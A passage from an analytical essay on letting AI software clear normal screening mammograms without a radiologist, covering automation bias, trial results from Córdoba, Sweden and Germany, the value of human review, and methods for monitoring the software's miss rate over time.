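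By this standard, screening mammograms are a better candidate for automation than the smoker's chest X-ray, which needs more discretion. But Green's standard of trustworthiness is stricter when a mistake could do more harm, and it requires access to the source code and training data, which a hospital that buys commercial software may not get.

A hospital could settle much of the dispute between the manager and the patient by measuring how much disease the software misses on its own, compared with the present service, and how many of those misses its radiologists would catch under the proposed check. If the check catches almost nothing, the manager is right if the software does well, and the patient is right if it does badly. If the check catches a good share of the misses, Green's fourth step fails at that hospital, and the remaining question is whether the check is worth its cost.

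### What a weak check still catches

A weak human check can still find things that the software can't, so weakness alone doesn't justify dropping it, though some supporters of automation argue that it does. The check's value depends on how many of the software's misses the radiologist finds, and her overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. A radiologist who overlooks the same faint tumours as the software adds nothing, however accurate she is in general, while even a mediocre one is useful if she overlooks different tumours.

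In the chest X-ray studies, the Danish hospital's radiologist had missed the same faint pneumonia as the software, but all three Dutch radiologists saw the mass on the X-ray that the other product had cleared.

Suppose the invented programme screens 100,000 women and the software clears 59,710 mammograms, ten of which show cancer. If the British results carried over, radiologists who saw the software's answer while confirming the normal reports would find about four of the ten cancers, and radiologists who read without it would find about seven. Checking with the answer visible would benefit about four women, though it would miss most of the cancers. It would take roughly 15,000 readings to find each cancer, and probably more, because cancers are so much rarer here than in the British test.

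This check also avoids one of the harms that Green describes, in which judges could turn a good recommendation into a bad decision. A radiologist who sees only the cleared scans can't dismiss a cancer that the software has flagged. At worst she wastes her time and recalls healthy women for tests they didn't need, and the programme has to count both against the check.

The case for dropping the human check is stronger if having it makes people careless. A manufacturer might accept a less sensitive operating point because a radiologist will look at the scan anyway, while the radiologist relaxes because the software has already looked. The two checks could then protect patients less well than a single check run by someone who knew there was no backup. This is a small-scale version of the false sense of security that Green describes. A programme can guard against it by choosing the operating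 point as if no radiologist would look at the scan.

### Designing a better check

The obvious way to reduce automation bias is to have radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's result. Sterz and colleagues suggest this, and Green thinks that a preliminary decision of one's own can help. The Italian radiologist Filippo Pesapane calls it the cheapest protection available in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

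Having radiologists assess a scan before they see the AI's rating isn't enough to prevent them from being misled. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, readers who saw the AI's rating first followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they made their own assessment first, they still changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI cut both figures by about half. The test had only six readers, and an error of one category is easier to accept than a missed tumour. But it suggests that people often give up their own opinion when an AI disagrees.

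A programme could record the radiologist's opinion before she sees the AI's result. If she wanted to recall the patient and the AI then reported a normal result, another specialist would review the mammogram even if she changed her mind. Under this rule, reading first would protect the patient whether or not it protected the radiologist from bias. The rule would also give specialists more disputed cases to settle.

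The heatmap result may not help much with normal reports. A heatmap lets a reader see that the software reacted to a harmless shadow, but it is less clear what she could learn from one when the software found nothing suspicious. Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

The effect of rarity is harder to design away. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in the laboratory, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked, which was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also increased false alarms. A hospital could imitate this remedy by adding mammograms with known cancers to the worklist, much as Evans and colleagues did. They propose their method as a way to audit readers.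 Adding test cases may not replace a second reader, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

Training has limits too. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a system fail during training get better at noticing its later failures, but Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify. A hospital has good reason to show radiologists real cancers that their software has cleared, but it shouldn't rely on that alone.

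A programme could also change the job itself by mixing some of the cleared mammograms, unlabelled, into the ordinary worklist instead of giving one radiologist a pile of scans labelled "normal". The radiologist would have no verdict to defer to, and cancers would be far less rare in her worklist than in the pile. The programme should choose these scans at random or by using patient information, because choosing them by the software's scores would bring back the circularity objection. If 600 of the 5,971 cleared mammograms were added to the worklist, radiologists would still read fewer than half of the 10,000 and would have about a one in ten chance of being shown the cancer that the software missed.

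## Whether better results justify removing the reader

Any human check of the cleared scans takes up radiologists' time, and nearly all the scans they look at will be healthy. Supporters of normal-case exclusion can ask why a programme should pay for this if women do just as well without it. Their argument goes like this:

1. A screening programme should use the reading method that harms women least.
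2. If AI clears the lowest-risk mammograms and radiologists read the others, women come to no more harm than under double reading.
3. A reader has no value apart from the results she helps to produce.
4. A programme may therefore stop giving the cleared mammograms to a reader.

The argument needs the third step because a programme might otherwise have a reason to keep the reader even if she changed nothing. Trials can test the second step, and a Spanish trial has now done so directly.

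### The Córdoba trial

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results of this trial, known as AITIC, which included 31,301 women in Córdoba's screening programme. It was a paired trial, meaning that every woman's scan went through two reading strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the scan without AI. In the other, commercial software called Transpara gave the scan a score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without any radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts:

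| | Double reading without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that no radiologist read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that only this strategy found | 24 | 54 |
| Share of women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy saved 39,834 readings, or 63.6%, and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women. Allegretto writes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate achieved noninferiority, while the trial paper reports that it did not. A new method is noninferior if a trial can rule out that it is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in recalls ran from 9.0% to 20.6%. Even the lowest value is outside the margin, so Allegretto's account must be wrong.

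If the second step means that no kind of harm may increase, it fails because recalls increased. But the AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, or about seven extra recalls per extra cancer. The programme already accepts about that rate, since roughly 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy.

Of the 24 cancers the AI strategy is known to have missed, 11 were in scans the software had cleared. The other 13, more than half, must have been in scans that two radiologists read with the software's help and still passed as normal.

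Eleven cancers in 19,917 cleared scans is about one in 1,800. The true figure is probably higher, because the AITIC trial could count only the cancers that at least one strategy found. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) separates all the cancers in cleared scans from those that radiologists would have caught. The study ran an open-source model on 114,229 old mammograms from one American institution. At one threshold, the model cleared the mammograms of 223 women who received a cancer diagnosis within a year. Radiologists had missed 82 of these cancers too, so removing the reader would have added only the other 141 to the missed cancers. AITIC's 11 is also a net figure, which is the right one for judging what a programme loses by excluding scans. A woman with a normal report would want to know the gross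 figure, which includes the cancers that radiologists would also have missed.

### Two kinds of scan

About 45% of the women had digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast. Nine of the 11 cancers in the cleared scans were in this group. The trial's workload figures imply that the software cleared about 10,800 ordinary mammograms and 9,100 tomosynthesis scans. Standard reading therefore found a cancer in about one in 5,400 of the cleared mammograms and one in 1,000 of the cleared tomosynthesis scans. With so few cancers, the size of the gap is uncertain, but a programme that uses tomosynthesis shouldn't rely on the combined figure of one in 1,800.

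The benefits also differed by type of scan. With ordinary mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, which accounts for about 28 of the 30 extra cancers, and recalled an additional 1.3% of women. With tomosynthesis, detection and recall both stayed about the same. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* describes the results as consistent across both kinds of scan, which the paper's figures contradict.

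An earlier study of tomosynthesis gives more reason for caution. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) includes this simulation from Malmö, Sweden, in which radiologists did not read the half of 14,772 scans that the software scored lowest. The programme would have found 121 cancers instead of 127 and recalled 2.8% of women instead of 3.6%. For tomosynthesis, the evidence suggests that excluding low-scoring scans saves radiologists a great deal of work but may miss a few cancers.

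### What it costs to find one more cancer

If Córdoba had adopted the AI strategy but still had two radiologists read the 19,917 cleared scans, they would have found 11 more cancers in 39,834 readings, on the trial's figures. That is one cancer for about every 3,600 readings, compared with one for every 316 in double reading as a whole. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, allow one minute for a reading. At that rate, radiologists would spend about 60 hours finding each extra cancer. Tomosynthesis scans take longer to read, so the real figure would be higher.

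Reading these scans also leads to false alarms. The best figures come from PRAIM, the German study that Vara cites in support of its certificate. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used Vara's software. The software tagged the mammograms of 154,891 of these women as normal. Radiologists still read those mammograms, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about seven among all 260,739 women.

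These figures support the argument from outcomes. A recall can mean days of worry and sometimes a needle biopsy, and almost none of the women recalled from the normal-tagged group had cancer. Supporters can therefore say that excluding these scans from radiologist review spares women harm, even if radiologists have plenty of time to read them. Someone who thinks finding one cancer is worth 94 false alarms will disagree, and no trial can settle how many false alarms are too many.

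Replacing a reader with AI may save radiologists little time overall. Hovda and colleagues calculated that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of the working time of Norway's breast radiologists, who also examine women with symptoms and women recalled after screening. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 4.5% of their working time. Each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, so if recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra work would outweigh the saving. On the same assumptions, AITIC's additional recalls would use up about a third of the time its AI strategy saved. Hovda and colleagues did not analyse costs, but they note that licences, local testing and quality checks also require money and staff.

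### Does finding more cancers mean less harm?

The first step of the argument is about harm, but AITIC counted cancers found. Finding more cancers does not always reduce harm, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her to surgery or other treatment she does not need. The risk is greatest with in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. AITIC's AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers but 35% more in situ ones. In PRAIM, the AI group had one more cancer per 1,000 women than the control group, and in situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of that difference. Eisemann and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of overdiagnosis.

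Counting cancers also treats all misses alike, although some do far more harm than others, as the chest X-ray tests showed.

Interval cancers are a better measure of harm, because a method that finds dangerous tumours early should leave fewer to appear before the next screen. AITIC could not measure this because doctors diagnosed every cancer that either strategy found, so the 11 women whose scans the software had wrongly cleared did not have to wait for symptoms. Nobody can tell how many of those 11 tumours would have become interval cancers if the software's decision had stood, or how many of the 54 that only the AI strategy found would have done so without it. Because no woman in the trial depended on the software alone, the trial also cannot show how radiologists would read the scans left to them if they knew that nobody was looking at the rest.

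MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, avoided this problem by randomly assigning each woman to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 82 interval cancers over two years among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the control group, which it presents as a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval, given in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was noninferior, and it established that it was. It did not establish a reduction, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, also calls the 12% nonsignificant.

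Detection and harm are also only loosely connected. Screening found 338 cancers in MASAI's AI group, 76 more than the 262 in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have turned up at a later screen, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel takes the more favourable view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

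MASAI is the strongest evidence that AI-supported screening is safe, but it did not test normal-case exclusion. MASAI and AITIC used the same version of Transpara and the same 1 to 10 scale, but in MASAI one radiologist read every scan that scored 1 to 7, the scores at which AITIC removed both readers. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI" because at least one radiologist still had to read each scan. MASAI supports going from two readers to one, but going from one to none is a bigger step because a second reader mainly catches cancers that the first one misses.

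### Two changes in one trial

AITIC's AI strategy differed from double reading in two ways. It gave radiologists AI help with the higher-risk scans, and it left the low-risk scans without a reader. The trial reported the combined effect, but its counts allow us to separate the two:

- On the scans that radiologists still read, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed and missed 13 that standard reading found, a gain of 41.
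- On the scans that nobody read, it missed 11 that standard reading found and could not gain any.

The gain of 41 and the loss of 11 make up the 30 additional cancers. A programme could therefore have kept the gain and avoided the loss by giving radiologists AI help while still having them read everything. The first two rows of this table are the trial's results, and the last two follow from its counts:

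| Strategy | Readings | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every scan, no AI | 62,602 | 198 |
| AI help on higher-risk scans, no reader for the rest | 22,768 | 228 |
| AI help on higher-risk scans, one reader for the rest | 42,685 | about 234 to 239 |
| AI help on higher-risk scans, two readers for the rest | 62,602 | 239 |

The third row is a range because at least one of the two standard readers must have noticed each of the 11 cancers, so a single reader would have found at least half of them on average. This assumes the single reader doesn't see the software's score.

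This bundling objection is a serious problem for the argument from outcomes. The argument's first step is that a programme should choose the method that harms women least. If missed cancers are the harm that matters most, that is the method in the last row, which keeps both readers. AITIC shows that exclusion combined with AI help finds more cancers than unaided double reading, but it doesn't show that exclusion does better than the same AI with the readers kept.

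Other studies also suggest that most of the gain comes from software helping radiologists. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, describe an earlier year in Córdoba when radiologists read every scan with the same software. They found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 5.8 the year before, and only one of the 108 cancers was in a scan that the software rated low-risk. The comparison is weak because the comparison year began in March 2020, just after the pandemic reached Spain, and the women who came for screening may have differed. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, warn that the larger and more precise gains from AI come from studies without random assignment, as one would expect if differences between the groups explained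 part of the gains.

PRAIM was not randomised either, but it separates the effects of the two changes more directly. With radiologists reading every scan, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher than the control group's. Much of the help came from a "safety net" that prompted radiologists to look again at mammograms they had passed but the software had rated highly suspicious. It led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues then recalculated the results as if nobody had read the normal-tagged mammograms. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15.0% lower instead of 2.5% lower. In that calculation, the AI help produced almost all the gain in detection, while leaving normal-tagged mammograms unread would have missed a few cancers and prevented many recalls.

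The pooled evidence also mixes the two changes. Sossavi and colleagues combined five studies in which AI decided how many people would read a scan. They found 2% more cancers than with conventional reading (95% confidence interval: 2% fewer to 7% more). In one of the five studies, MASAI, at least one person read every scan. The studies also set their thresholds to preserve the programme's usual detection rate, which partly explains the close match.

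### Can the supporters answer?

Excluding the scans that software classifies as normal may itself make radiologists better at reading the rest. Bernstein and colleagues give several possible reasons: radiologists have fewer scans to read, a larger share of those scans contain cancer, and radiologists know that the software selected each one for review. If so, radiologists found some of the 41 extra cancers because they did not read the excluded scans.

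Whether radiologists could improve enough on the remaining scans to make up for the cancers the AI clears depends on its threshold. At a cautious threshold, Bernstein's model cleared 36% of the mammograms, including 30 with cancers that radiologists had found. Radiologists had missed 129 cancers among the remaining mammograms, so they would have to find about a quarter of those to make up for the 30. At a looser threshold, the model cleared 75% of the mammograms, including 141 with cancers that radiologists had found, while radiologists had missed only 66 among the rest. Even if they had found all 66, the programme would have missed 75 more cancers than before. How much radiologists would improve is unknown, and Bernstein and colleagues present their figures as hypothetical. A programme could also try to get the same benefit without excluding any scans, by giving radiologists the higher-risk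 and low-risk scans in separate batches.

The better answer is that the programme can't have everything listed in the table. If it has too few radiologists, keeping two readers for low-risk scans means longer waits for other patients. The argument's first step should then be that a programme ought to use the method that harms patients least with the staff it has. The 60 hours spent finding one more cancer must be weighed against other uses of that time, such as examining women who have already found a lump. This is a good argument, but each programme has to show that it is short of radiologists and that the time it saves goes to patients who need it.

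A programme should also check how many cancers its readers find in scans the AI tags as normal. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI viewer found a cancer in one of every 7,700 normal-tagged mammograms, while the control group found one in 4,300. The difference may arise because radiologists chose which viewer to use for each mammogram, but automation bias could also explain it. Half of the normal-tagged mammograms took 16 seconds or less to read. A programme that keeps its readers but shows them the "normal" tag first may lose part of the benefit of having them.

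A fair test would use AI in both groups and vary only whether anyone reads the cleared scans. It would have to be very large. If all 11 cancers in Córdoba's cleared scans had become interval cancers, the rate would have risen by about 0.35 per 1,000 women. MASAI, with over 100,000 women, could not rule out an increase nearly that large. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that even the difference in detection rates, which is easier to measure, narrowly missed statistical significance in MASAI's interim analysis of 80,033 women.

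### London on accuracy and explanation

Even if a programme has done all this and the results favour exclusion, a critic might object that nobody can say why the software gave a particular scan a low score. The philosopher Alex John London answers this objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that they were right to use both because there was good evidence that patients benefited. Convincing medical explanations have often turned out to be wrong. If a hospital rejects a more accurate system because a less accurate one is easier to explain, its patients are worse off.

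London's argument answers the demand for explanation well. A radiologist who passes a mammogram as normal can often say little more than that she saw nothing suspicious. But London also expects evidence that a system is accurate in a hospital's intended use, which is harder to supply. Ciurescu and colleagues combined 14 studies of AI reading mammograms on its own. They measured the chance that the software would score a mammogram with cancer higher than one without, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect sorting. The average was 89%, but they estimate that it could be anywhere from 73% to 96% in a new setting. They conclude that a programme must test the software on its own scans first, and that the evidence up to the end of 2025, before AITIC reported, did not support AI as an autonomous replacement for radiologists.

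The comparison with lithium also gives only limited support for removing the reader, because a doctor who prescribes lithium keeps control of the treatment. She may not know why it works, but she measures the level in the patient's blood, asks about side effects and can stop the treatment. London gives a programme a reason to trust software it cannot explain, but the third step of the argument, that a reader has no value apart from results, needs separate support.

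### Does control matter apart from results?

Control is valuable partly because results can change after a trial ends. The Córdoba researchers, quoted in Radiology Business, say that a programme without radiologist review would need automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance. A radiologist looking for a tumour can also notice that the image is blurred, which AITIC's count of cancers doesn't measure separately. These reasons all concern future outcomes, so someone who accepts the argument from outcomes can agree with them.

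Software that never got worse and found every cancer a radiologist would find, and more, would test whether human control matters for its own sake. If only results matter, nothing would be lost by removing the radiologists. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, something could still be lost, because if the software missed a woman's cancer, the decision that harmed her might not be traceable to anyone.

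That seems a real loss, but it does not follow that a programme should accept more missed cancers to avoid it. A woman whose tumour only the AI strategy found would have good reason to object if the programme gave up that strategy to have someone read every scan. Women who are worse off because no radiologist reads their scans have a complaint too, and whether the policy is fair to them is a separate question. But a well-informed person who approved the operating point can satisfy the tracing condition without a reader for each scan. A radiologist who reads thousands of cleared scans for each cancer she finds adds little to that person's responsibility, and her reading is useful mainly for finding those cancers.

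The third step is therefore nearly true of readers, but it would be false of control as a whole. A programme with evidence as good as AITIC's, from its own scans, could reasonably stop reading the low-risk ones if it had a better use for its radiologists' time. It would still need people who would notice if the rate of missed cancers doubled from one in 1,800 cleared scans to one in 900. The researchers in Córdoba could count the 11 cancers only because two radiologists had read every scan that the software cleared.

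## Supervising the system instead of each case

If radiologists stop reading the scans that the software clears, the screening programme can no longer count the cancers in them, so it needs another way to check that the software still works. Vara says it can do this with ATMON, a system that monitors the software at each screening site. The company credits its certificate more to ATMON than to its AI model.

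Whether control can move from the single scan to the system depends on what people can do at that level. They have six main instruments:

| Instrument | Who acts | On what information | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the operating point | The person who answers for the software | Tests on the programme's own scans | Before the software clears anything, and after each change |
| Limiting the eligible patients | The programme, through rules that staff and software apply | Age, symptoms, type of scanner | Before the software scores the scan |
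| Re-reading a random sample | Radiologists | The cleared scans themselves | Days for a woman in the sample, often years for a trend |
| Watching for drift | A monitoring team and the manufacturer | Scores, share of scans cleared, recalls, equipment changes | A day to several weeks |
| Requesting a reading | The referring doctor | The patient's symptoms | As soon as the doctor doubts the report |
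| Returning to full human reading | A person with authority, or software that applies set limits | Any of the signals above | As soon as enough radiologists are free |

### What is known about ATMON

According to Vara, ATMON tracks each site's operating point, changes in its mammography machines, system health, daily performance signals, how many cancers the site finds and how many women it recalls. If these signals move outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara does not mention re-reading a sample of the cleared mammograms in its announcements.

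This account comes entirely from Vara, which gives neither the limits nor the time ATMON takes to react, and describes no test in which someone introduced a fault to see whether ATMON would catch it. A notified body, an organisation that certifies products under European law, assessed the product, but The Next Web reports that Vara has not said which one. There is even less published evidence. Eisemann and colleagues, whose second author is Vara's chief technology officer, say that the company monitored the AI's predictions live during the PRAIM study and that this helped make the AI's introduction safe, but they did not measure what the monitoring caught.

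Vara's press release also says ATMON provides "continuous human oversight", but the system it describes is software that monitors other software and switches it off automatically. People control that arrangement only if they chose the limits, understand them and can act when ATMON fails to.

### Choosing the operating point again and again

A looser operating point can look harmless on average while the scans it adds are much riskier. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* simulated several rules on 99,489 Norwegian examinations, using software that scores each one from 1 to 10. Radiologists had found 688 cancers in them. The last two columns of this table follow from the study's counts:

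| Scores the software clears | Scans cleared | Cancers cleared | Average | Among the scans added to the 1–7 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 55,150 | 15 | 1 in 3,700 | – |
| 1–7 | 70,447 | 21 | 1 in 3,400 | – |
| 1–7, but 1–9 for the densest breasts | 71,715 | 23 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 630 |
| 1–7, but 1–9 for the two densest groups | 76,619 | 33 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 510 |

Whoever approves the operating point should therefore ask about the additional scans a looser rule would clear, and be wary of a result with no missed cancers. In a Swedish simulation, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, a strict setting removed 1,829 normal examinations without missing a cancer. When a test finds no cases in *n* scans, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. For 1,829 scans, that limit is 1.6 per 1,000, about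 three times the rate in Córdoba.

The right threshold also depends on the machine that took the image. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran commercial software on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. The software scores each scan from 0 to 100, and the threshold that best separated cancer from healthy tissue was 37 on Siemens machines, 30 on GE's and 16 on Philips's, so the same score can mean different things on different machines. With a single threshold of 23, the software missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machines, and two on each of the other makes. It still missed eight on the Philips machines when they had their own threshold, and the researchers suggest that screening programmes may have to withdraw AI from some devices. The software was picking out suspicious scans, which requires a much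 higher threshold than clearing normal ones, so these results do not predict how many cancers would be missed if AI cleared normal scans without a radiologist.

A programme therefore has to revisit the operating point whenever its equipment changes. According to Vara's press release, ATMON "sets" it at each site. If the software changes the threshold without anyone's approval, the head of radiology has accepted only the old balance between missed cancers and workload, and the tracing condition may no longer hold.

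### Keeping the wrong patients out

Eligibility rules are the quickest of the six instruments because they work before the software makes a mistake. Vara's certificate, for example, excludes women with symptoms. Such rules can exclude many scans. In a Scottish trial at NHS Grampian, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI did not read 10.4% of the examinations it received because they met its exclusion criteria.

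A rule fails if the staff who work with the software do not know about it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) gives the example of a child with bleeding in the brain. The hospital's software moves urgent head scans to the top of the worklist, but its makers did not design it for children. The radiographer notices the abnormality but says nothing, assuming the software will flag it, and the report comes several hours late. The hospital then sends every child's head scan to the top of the list, whatever it shows. Normal-case exclusion needs the same kind of default. If the software cannot process a scan, or nobody is sure that the patient is eligible, the scan should go to a radiologist.

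### How many scans must someone re-read?

The college also describes how a hospital might audit software that looks for collapsed lungs. In the simple version, staff check the X-rays that the software flagged, and in the fuller version, they compare its results with the radiologists' reports. Neither version covers the X-rays that the software cleared as normal, so Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of them.

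The difficulty is that misses are rare. Suppose that radiologists who re-read cleared mammograms normally find 0.55 cancers per 1,000, as in Córdoba, and the programme wants to know if that rate doubles to 1.10. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling. The number of scans to re-read is approximately

*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

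where *p*₀ is the old rate, *p*₁ is the doubled rate, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard values for a one-sided 5% risk and an 80% chance. With the two rates filled in:

*n* = [1.645 × 0.02345 + 0.842 × 0.03315]² ÷ 0.00055² ≈ 14,600

In 14,600 scans, radiologists would expect to find about eight cancers at the old rate and 16 if the rate doubled. The programme would raise the alarm at about 13. An exact calculation, which is more accurate for such small counts, gives about 16,500 scans instead of 14,600.

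The amount of reading is manageable, since 14,600 scans at one minute each take about 240 hours. But if radiologists re-read 5% of the cleared scans, the software must clear about 290,000 before they have read enough. If the miss rate doubled at the start of that period, about 160 more women than usual would receive a false normal result by the end of it, and the audit would find only about eight of them.

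How long this takes depends on the size of the programme. A typical site in PRAIM screened about 40,000 women in 20 months. If the software cleared 57% of mammograms, the share it tagged normal in the study, it would clear nearly 14,000 a year at such a site. PRAIM also gives a second starting rate of 0.17 cancers per 1,000 examinations, based on the 45 cancers radiologists found in 262,055 examinations tagged normal.

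| Change in the miss rate | Scans to re-read | Scans cleared, at a 5% sample | Time at one typical site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles from 0.55 per 1,000 | 14,600 | 290,000 | 21 years |
| Doubles from 0.17 per 1,000 | 47,000 | 940,000 | 68 years |
| Rises tenfold from 0.55 per 1,000 | 550 | 11,000 | 10 months |

The better the software, the longer it takes to notice that it has become worse, although a doubling from a very low rate also harms fewer women. At a single site, an audit of this size can reveal a severe decline but not a moderate one. Even re-reading every cleared mammogram would take more than a year to reveal a doubling from 0.55. The software would also change during that time. During PRAIM, Vara released ten updates and changed the underlying AI models three times, so one site's audit would mix results from many versions.

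Pooling results from all the sites would give the programme enough readings much sooner. Vara says that German sites put more than 250,000 screenings a month through its software. If the software cleared 57% of them and every site re-read 5% of the cleared mammograms, the programme would have its 14,600 readings in about two months. The national total would show if a new version of the software had become worse everywhere, but it would not reveal a fault at one site. To detect such a fault, the programme could vary the share of mammograms that each site re-reads. If a site's radiologists read all the cleared mammograms in the first two weeks after a new machine arrives, they would read about 530, almost enough to notice a tenfold rise.

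### Misses that surface years later

If no one re-reads the scans, a missed cancer is discovered only when the woman feels a lump or returns for her next screen. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues followed women from five British screening services for 39 months to count such cases (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They found that the services' own databases could be missing interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens, so a local monitoring team might not learn of every case even then.

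An interval cancer doesn't prove that the software made a mistake, either. In a Swiss programme, radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that 68.9% showed nothing abnormal and the other 31.1% were possible misses. To learn from these cases, a programme has to find the earlier scan, check whether software or people had passed it, and have someone judge whether the tumour was visible.

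ATMON also tracks the number of cancers each site finds, which is available sooner. If the software starts clearing more scans that contain cancer, radiologists should find fewer cancers. But the drop would be slight, because nearly all the cancers are in the scans that radiologists still read. If the software's misses in Córdoba had doubled from 11 to 22, the detection rate would have fallen from about 7.3 to 6.9 per 1,000 women. By the same method as above, a programme would need to screen about 360,000 women to detect that drop. The final record of a diagnosis can also take several months, and Eisemann and colleagues waited at least 200 days for theirs.

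### What can change overnight

Other signals quickly show that something about the system has changed, although they do not count missed cancers. The most useful is probably the share of scans that the software flags or clears. The software flagged 5.0% of mammograms from the Swiss Philips machines and 23.5% of those from the Siemens machines, with median scores of 3 and 10. A monitoring team that compared scores by machine could have seen this difference within days, long before it had counted enough cancers to detect a problem.

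The Royal College of Radiologists describes the opposite failure. After a routine upgrade of one site's mammography software changed the contrast and processing of the images, the AI's recall rate tripled and it flagged nearly half of all examinations. The site had to set a new threshold for the new version. This kind of fault wastes radiologists' time but does not hide cancers, and the extra work makes people notice it. If an upgrade instead made tumours fainter, the worklist would shrink, and a busy department might welcome that. The share of cleared scans therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit.

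Kelly and colleagues tried such monitoring with Google's mammography software at two London services, without letting the software affect any woman's care. They set its operating point using data collected about eight years earlier. After roughly two weeks they reviewed its recall rate, since nobody could yet know which cancers it had missed. They wanted that rate to be at most two percentage points higher than the first human reader's.

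| Service | Before the adjustment: software / first reader | After the adjustment: software / first reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% / 3.8% | 6.7% / 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% / 5.3% | 10.0% / 4.7% |

The quick review found a real problem, but the adjustment fully solved it at only one service. Kelly and colleagues also warn that drift is hard to detect because recall rates varied so much from week to week. Checking whether the software works equally well for different groups takes even longer. They estimate that this check requires 150 to 200 cancers found by screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, in each group.

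Some faults occur before the AI reads a scan. In the Grampian trial, an old coding error ended the session whenever a mammography machine had been inactive for 30 minutes, and the images of 4,992 women (29.1% of the total) never reached the software. Comparing the number of scans taken each day with the number scored would reveal such a fault the same day.

These signals cannot replace a count of misses, however. Suppose the software stopped detecting one uncommon kind of tumour and its misses in Córdoba doubled. The share of scans it cleared would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. To look for this kind of failure, a programme could keep a collection of old mammograms with known cancers, including unusual ones, and run every new software version on them before using it. This test gives a result the same day, but it checks only the software and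 cannot show how a new scanner will affect the images. For that, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which the software scores current scans but nobody acts on the results. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) did this with chest X-rays at several centres in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*.

Monitoring also has to cover how people use the system. In PRAIM, some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. This biased the comparison so badly that the researchers had to change their analysis. They learned about the switching from feedback sessions with radiologists.

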